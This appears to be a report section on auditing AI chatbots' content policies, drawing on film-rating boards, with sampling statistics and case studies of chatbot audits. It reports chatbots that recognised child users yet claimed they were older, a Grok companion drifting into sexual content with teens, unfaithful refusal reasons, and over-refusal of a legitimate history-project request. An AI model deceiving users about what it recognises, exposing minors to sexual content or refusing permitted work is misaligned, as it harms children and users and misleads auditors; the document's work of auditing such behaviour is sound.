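CineSubBench is a harder test than the one a board's raters face because the models had subtitles but no pictures. Subtitles don't show nudity or a silent stabbing, so some of the errors may come from missing information, and a model that could process the video might do considerably better. Stronger models have also been released since the test, so its scores are a poor measure of what the best systems can do now.

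The models' memory of the films could have raised the scores instead. Film ratings are widely available online, and a model may recognise a famous film from its dialogue and recall its rating. Nayeem and colleagues tested five models' memory for plots and genres by giving them only a film's title and year. Compared with their results from subtitles, three models described the films about as well, and all five identified genres better. The researchers did not run this test for ratings.

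Memory could explain the high scores for the United States, Britain and Australia, whose ratings probably appear online more often than Brazil's or Sweden's. But it can't explain every result. Sol predicted NC-17 for *The Master*, which is unlikely if it was recalling the film's well-known R rating. Testing the models on films released after their training ended would separate memory from judgement, and boards rate enough new films each year to make this possible.

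## How could an AI content policy be audited?

An audit of a content policy compares what a model writes with what the policy allows. Age-rating boards do much the same when they check self-ratings, and most of their methods carry over to AI. Suppose an outside auditor wants to know how well a story-writing model follows the invented rule on violence, which has four levels and bars teenagers from reading anything above level 2.

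### What counts as an error

The auditor should define what counts as a match before seeing any results, because the check of Netflix's tool produced match rates from 74% to 94% depending on the definition. One option is to count a story as correct if raters place it at or below the level the account allows, which measures what readers see. A stricter option is to have the model rate its own story and count it as correct only if raters choose the same level, which measures how well the model applies the scale. A model that wrote only level 1 stories but labelled them all level 2 would always pass the first test and fail the second.

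Refusals need a separate definition of error because they leave no story to rate. Raters have to read the request and decide whether a story within the limit could have satisfied it. If a sixteen-year-old asks for a story about a soldier's death for a history project and the model refuses, it has made an error even though it produced nothing violent.

Giving a teenager a level 3 story is an under-rating, and refusing the history project is an over-rating. The auditor could set a separate tolerance for each, such as 1 in 1,000 for under-ratings and 1 in 50 for over-ratings. Separate tolerances would have exposed the rise in the Netflix tool's over-ratings, which was largely hidden in Australia's "broadly consistent" figure. The tolerances could also differ by age, since refusing to write an adult novelist's battle scene is probably a worse mistake than making it slightly too bloody.

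### Blind raters and stated reasons

At least two trained raters should judge each output without knowing which model wrote it, how the model rated it or why the auditor selected it. In the Netflix pilot, by contrast, the board knew the tool's rating, and it is easy to accept an existing rating in a borderline case.

The raters don't need to know the user's age either, because they only choose a level, and the auditor compares it with the account's limit afterwards. The raters do need to see the earlier conversation, since a user may have built up a level 3 scene through several small requests.

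After choosing a level, the raters can look at the model's stated reason. Suppose the model refuses to write a scene in which a named colleague is stabbed, and the reason it gives is that the scene "contains blood". The refusal is correct, but the rule forbids the scene because the victim is a real person. A model that refuses only bloody scenes might still write one in which the same colleague is strangled.

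The auditor can also test whether a stated reason affected the model's decision. If the stated reason for a refusal is that the victim is real, the auditor can repeat the request with an invented character. A second refusal would suggest that the stated reason was not the whole explanation.

### How many outputs are enough?

The auditor needs a random sample to estimate the error rate and a separate, targeted sample to find faults. The targeted sample could include complaints, long conversations and accounts that the company's software recently moved from adult to teenage settings. Combining the two samples would make the resulting rate as hard to interpret as Australia's 83% revocation rate for games.

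Even a random sample gives only a range for the error rate. In the 2018 Netflix check, the tool rated 4 of 66 titles (6%) too low. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates consistent with that result, runs from about 2% to 15%.

| Failures | Outputs checked | Rate in the sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66 | 6% | 2% to 15% |
| 24 | 400 | 6% | 4% to 9% |
| 240 | 4,000 | 6% | 5.3% to 6.8% |
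| 0 | 300 | 0% | Up to 1% |
| 0 | 300,000 | 0% | Up to 0.001% |

The last two rows use a shortcut for samples with no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random outputs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample large enough to make that chance only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3 / *p*.

To show that a failure is rarer than 1 in 100,000, an auditor needs about 300,000 clean outputs. If one output fails, the auditor needs about 474,000 in total. At one minute per output, reviewing 300,000 outputs would take one person 5,000 hours, or roughly three working years.

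A service that writes 10 million replies a day to teenagers would produce 100 failures a day even if it met a target of 1 failure in 100,000 replies.

The overall failure rate can also hide a serious problem. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 comes from a teenager who wants gore, and the model wrongly supplies it one time in ten. The overall failure rate is then only 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 300,000 outputs would include only about 30 of these requests and three failures. An auditor who instead collected 300 such requests would find about 30 failures, enough to make the problem obvious.

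An efficient audit sorts real requests by type, samples the risky types more heavily, and weights each type's result by how common that type is. The auditor still needs a random sample of all real requests to work out those weights, for example whether teenagers ask for gore once in 10,000 requests or once in 100.

### Letting software read first

An AI judge can screen far more outputs than people can, but people have to measure how often it is wrong. Suppose a judge screens 10,000 stories and flags 500. Human raters check a random 200 of the flagged stories and find that 120 (60%) break the rule. They also check a random 500 of the 9,500 unflagged stories and find five violations (1%).

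| Pile | Stories | Share that break the rule | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4% | 395 |

The raters have read 700 of the 10,000 stories, and the estimated violation rate is 4%, lower than the 5% that the judge flagged. But they found only five violations in the 500 unflagged stories they read, which is too few for a precise estimate. The judge could plausibly have missed anywhere from 40 to 220 violating stories, so any extra reading time should probably go to the unflagged pile.

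Missed violations matter even more when the auditor wants to show that a failure is very rare. If people check the judge's flags and find no real violations, the auditor needs 300,000 outputs with a judge that catches every violation, about 333,000 with one that catches 90%, and 600,000 with one that catches half.

Estimating the share of violations an AI judge catches requires a collection of known violations. A judge that catches 90 out of 100 of them could have a true rate from about 83% to 94%. It may also do worse in practice, because known violations are probably the easier ones to find. Adding a second AI judge helps less than it seems to, since both judges can make the same mistakes.

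### Private conversations

A film board can watch any film it wants to check, but most of a chatbot's outputs are in private conversations. Many users would reasonably object to an auditor reading a conversation about their marriage or health to check whether the chatbot follows a rule about violence.

The auditor could ask users for permission to read their conversations, but those who agree may have milder conversations than those who don't. To check for this, an AI judge running inside the company's systems could count violations in both groups and give the auditor only the totals, so nobody would read the conversations of people who declined. If the judge flagged 1 in 1,000 replies among volunteers and 1 in 200 among everyone else, that would suggest the volunteers were a poor sample. It would be only a warning sign, because the judge might make different mistakes in the two groups.

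Alternatively, auditors could read conversations on the company's premises after the company has removed names and other personal details. This gives better evidence but relies on the company to draw the sample honestly, so the auditor should choose the random selection method and check the number of records against the service's total traffic. Removing names does not always hide who is speaking, and teenagers' conversations need particular care.

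Auditors who use invented accounts avoid the privacy problem. They can see how the model responds to a given request, but not how often real users make it.

### Checking again after a change

A company can change its model or policy at any time, so last month's results may no longer apply. A board that checks its raters for drift needs only one reference set, but an AI auditor needs two:

- **Fixed outputs** with settled ratings show whether the raters or the AI judge have changed.
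- **Fixed requests**, which the auditor sends to each new version, show whether the model has changed.

Suppose the auditor sends the same 500 requests before and after an update. The result changes for 30 of them, with 24 stories moving above the limit and six moving below it. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen only about once in 700 times. The update has probably made the model more permissive, as long as the raters still give the fixed outputs the same ratings as before. The auditor should send each request several times, because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

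The test requests have to stay secret, or the company could train the model to pass the test. But outsiders need to see some of them to judge whether the test is fair. The auditor could publish half of the requests after each audit and replace them with new ones.

### Appeals and publication

Users should be able to appeal a refusal, as distributors can appeal a rating. But some of the people with the best reasons to complain, such as a woman whose colleague has requested a story about her murder, never see the conversation. Australia's rule that any "person aggrieved" can seek a review is therefore a better model for AI than CARA's narrower rule.

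Different raters should decide the appeal, and the company could publish the result as a new worked case. But appeals are a poor guide to the error rate, because a teenager who receives a scene that is too gory has little reason to report it, especially if he requested it.

The company should also be able to challenge the audit's findings before publication, but not to veto the report. A fixed period to respond, like the seven days that accredited classifiers get in Australia, would let it point out errors, such as an adult's account listed as a teenager's.

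An audit report should give the number of outputs in each sample, the definition of a match, both kinds of error, how closely the raters agreed, and the dates and versions tested. An AI auditor can't list private conversations the way Australia listed the Netflix titles, but it could publish the counts and the results for invented requests.

### Do chatbots notice children?

Some outside audits of chatbots already exist. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity would act on signs that a user was under 13. All five services barred children under 13 in their privacy policies, although Google allowed accounts supervised by parents.

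The researchers wrote messages for children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11 and matched the spelling to each age. Some messages stated the child's age, school year or birthday. Others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning *Peppa Pig* or asking for help with simple sums. After each message, the researchers asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. They ended every chat by asking for a short poem about dogs, to see whether the chatbot had blocked the user.

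The researchers ran 1,050 chats in December 2025 and January 2026, including some with teenage and adult messages for comparison. When a child's message stated the age directly or indirectly, the chatbots correctly guessed that the user was under 13 in 93% of short chats and 99% of checks in longer ones. They were right only 19% of the time after a single hint and 42% after six. But no chatbot ever blocked a child.

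Of the 1,050 chats, 720 simulated children, and 360 of those included a clear statement of age. The services blocked none of these 360 chats. By the rule of three, that would put the true blocking rate below 1%. The estimate is less precise than this suggests because the 360 chats reused only 20 messages, but such a consistent result is still strong evidence that these services did not enforce their own rule.

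Figueira and colleagues also accuse the chatbots of "willful ignorance", meaning they recognised children but would not admit it. In one chat, ChatGPT worked out from a birthday that the user was five, then insisted that the user was 16. The chatbots also guessed teenagers' and adults' ages from hints much more accurately than children's. This is weaker evidence, because a chatbot that assumed every user was an adult until told otherwise would also do well with adults and badly with children. Many of the hints for eleven-year-olds were also subtle, such as a question about single-celled organisms for a science project.

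The study shows how people and software can share the labelling. Two researchers independently labelled a third of the data, with a kappa of 0.93, and then resolved their disagreements. Google's Gemini 3 matched their final labels 94% of the time and then labelled the rest. But if no chatbot blocked anyone, the researchers' third contained no examples of a block, so the 94% figure doesn't measure whether Gemini would have recognised one. Gemini probably didn't miss a block here, because a block would normally have stopped the chat. The lack of examples would matter much more in an audit of subtle violations.

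The researchers used the chatbots without logging in, to stop one chat from affecting another. Their results therefore don't cover any age checks that apply only to accounts, and they predate ChatGPT for Teens.

### A search for faults in Grok

*Grok and @grok on X* (2026), a risk assessment by the non-profit Common Sense Media, is closer to a targeted sample. Testers created accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and tried Grok's app, website and X account on free and paid plans. They tested text, voice, images, video and companions with and without Kids Mode, the children's setting.

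They rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". The website did not check ages, and the app relied on users to state theirs. Even in Kids Mode, Grok produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas. At the time, Apple's store rated the app 13+ and Google's rated it T for Teen.

Users who gave an age under 18 could talk to only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, it began replying in the voices of adult companions and let teenagers reach sexual content. An auditor who checked only its first few replies would have missed this failure.

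Grok also changed while Common Sense Media was testing it. xAI moved image generation behind a paid subscription in early January and restricted the editing of real people's photographs about a week later. Testers could still produce revealing fake images quite easily from a free account after that, so an auditor who relied on xAI's announcement would have reached the wrong conclusion.

Common Sense Media acknowledges that its test accounts may not have found every harmful output. Its main findings describe the kinds of failure but not how often they happen. These findings may be enough for a parent to decide to keep a child off Grok, but they aren't enough to show whether the next version is safer.

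With Grok, for example, the result can depend heavily on who makes the request and how. Three ways of reaching it, five kinds of output and two Kids Mode settings make up to 30 combinations, or 150 if the auditor tests five ages. Showing a failure rate below 1% in every combination would take 300 clean outputs for each, or 45,000 in total. An auditor could instead concentrate on the combinations that teenagers use most, and send the same request from accounts that differ in only one respect, such as age. If accounts set to ages 13 and 17 get different stories, the age setting is probably the cause.

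### Britain's trial of the BBFC as auditor

Britain is considering whether its film board, the BBFC, should audit online pornography. The BBFC already refuses to classify some pornography for sale on disc, such as scenes in which adults role-play as children, but websites face no equivalent check. In February 2025 the UK government published *The Challenge of Regulating Online Pornography*, an independent review led by Gabby Bertin, a Conservative peer. It proposed content audits and an accreditation scheme.

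According to the BBFC's *Online safety*, Bertin recommended that the government appoint a body "such as the BBFC" to check whether platforms were dealing with prohibited and illegal material. In the BBFC's *1 in 3 adult pornography users exposed to violent or abusive content*, she argued that a new law could be ineffective unless a regulator actively checked whether sites complied. The BBFC says it is ready to take on the role, so it has an interest in the outcome.

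The government has moved towards the idea without fully adopting it. In March 2026 it promised a plan to close the gap between the rules for online and offline pornography. In April a minister told Parliament that the plan would "test audit and reporting functions" and consider how the BBFC's role fits with that of Ofcom, the communications regulator, according to *Pornography* (2026), Parallel Parliament's record of parliamentary answers. According to another answer on the site, the government promised to publish the plan within six months of the Crime and Policing Bill becoming law.

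In July the BBFC won a three-month contract for a pilot called "Audit of Internet Services", according to Melon Farmers' *UK Government Watch* (2026), which strongly opposes the idea. The pilot was to gather evidence on how available certain kinds of pornography are and how an auditor could monitor them at scale. Ministers are due to use the results to decide how to regulate pornography sites, but do not appear to have announced a permanent auditor since.

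New criminal offences took effect in England and Wales on 6 November. They cover possessing or publishing realistic pornography that shows strangulation, sex between certain relatives, or people who are or pretend to be under 16. Wells (2026) reported in *UK government to ban porn depicting strangulation and incest from November* that realistic AI-generated images count too.

Ten days later, the government announced further duties for pornography sites under Ofcom's rules. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026) says sites must use "hash matching", which compares their content with a database of known illegal material. The announcement gives the BBFC no role. Hash matching works well for copies of known images, but a newly generated image won't be in the database, so a person or other software still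 has to judge it.

Bertin also wants an auditor to spot-check performers' ages and consent, according to Melon Farmers. A wholly AI-generated person has no age and cannot consent, so the auditor would have to judge how old the person looks. That judgment is subjective, so the auditor would need to measure how often its raters agree.

Auditors of websites also have to decide what to sample. If 1% of a site's videos are prohibited but they attract 10% of its views, a random sample of videos will make the problem look much smaller than a random sample of views would. With chatbots, the share of replies that break a rule can similarly understate the share of users who see a violation. If 1 reply in 10,000 breaks a rule and each teenager receives 1,000 replies a year, nearly 10% of teenagers will see at least one violation in a year.

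### Who should pay?

Bertin has proposed that pornography companies, social media companies and search engines pay for the auditor, Melon Farmers reports. Boards already depend on industry money, and CARA gave the big studios' films milder ratings, which is some reason for concern, though favouritism may not be the cause. How open an audit is may also depend on who runs it. The Australian government department that checked Netflix's tool published every disagreement, while the BBFC, which audits Netflix under a contract, doesn't say in its announcements how often it disagrees with Netflix.

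A paid auditor could be lenient without lying, because each decision on a borderline case would be easy to defend. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 stories for teenagers are clearly above the limit and another 60 are borderline. An auditor who decided every borderline case in the company's favour would report a failure rate of 2%, while one who decided them all against the company would report 8%.

A second team could detect this by rating a random tenth of the stories without seeing the first team's results. Honest disagreements should go in both directions. If the second team is nearly always stricter, the first team is probably too lenient, or the teams understand the rule differently.

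A regulator could choose the auditor and pay it from a common industry fund, so that no company could punish a harsh report by hiring someone else. The auditor would still depend on the industry as a whole. University researchers like Figueira's team don't need a contract with the companies they test, but they can see only what the public sees. Getting a random sample of real conversations requires the company's cooperation, which a regulator could make compulsory.
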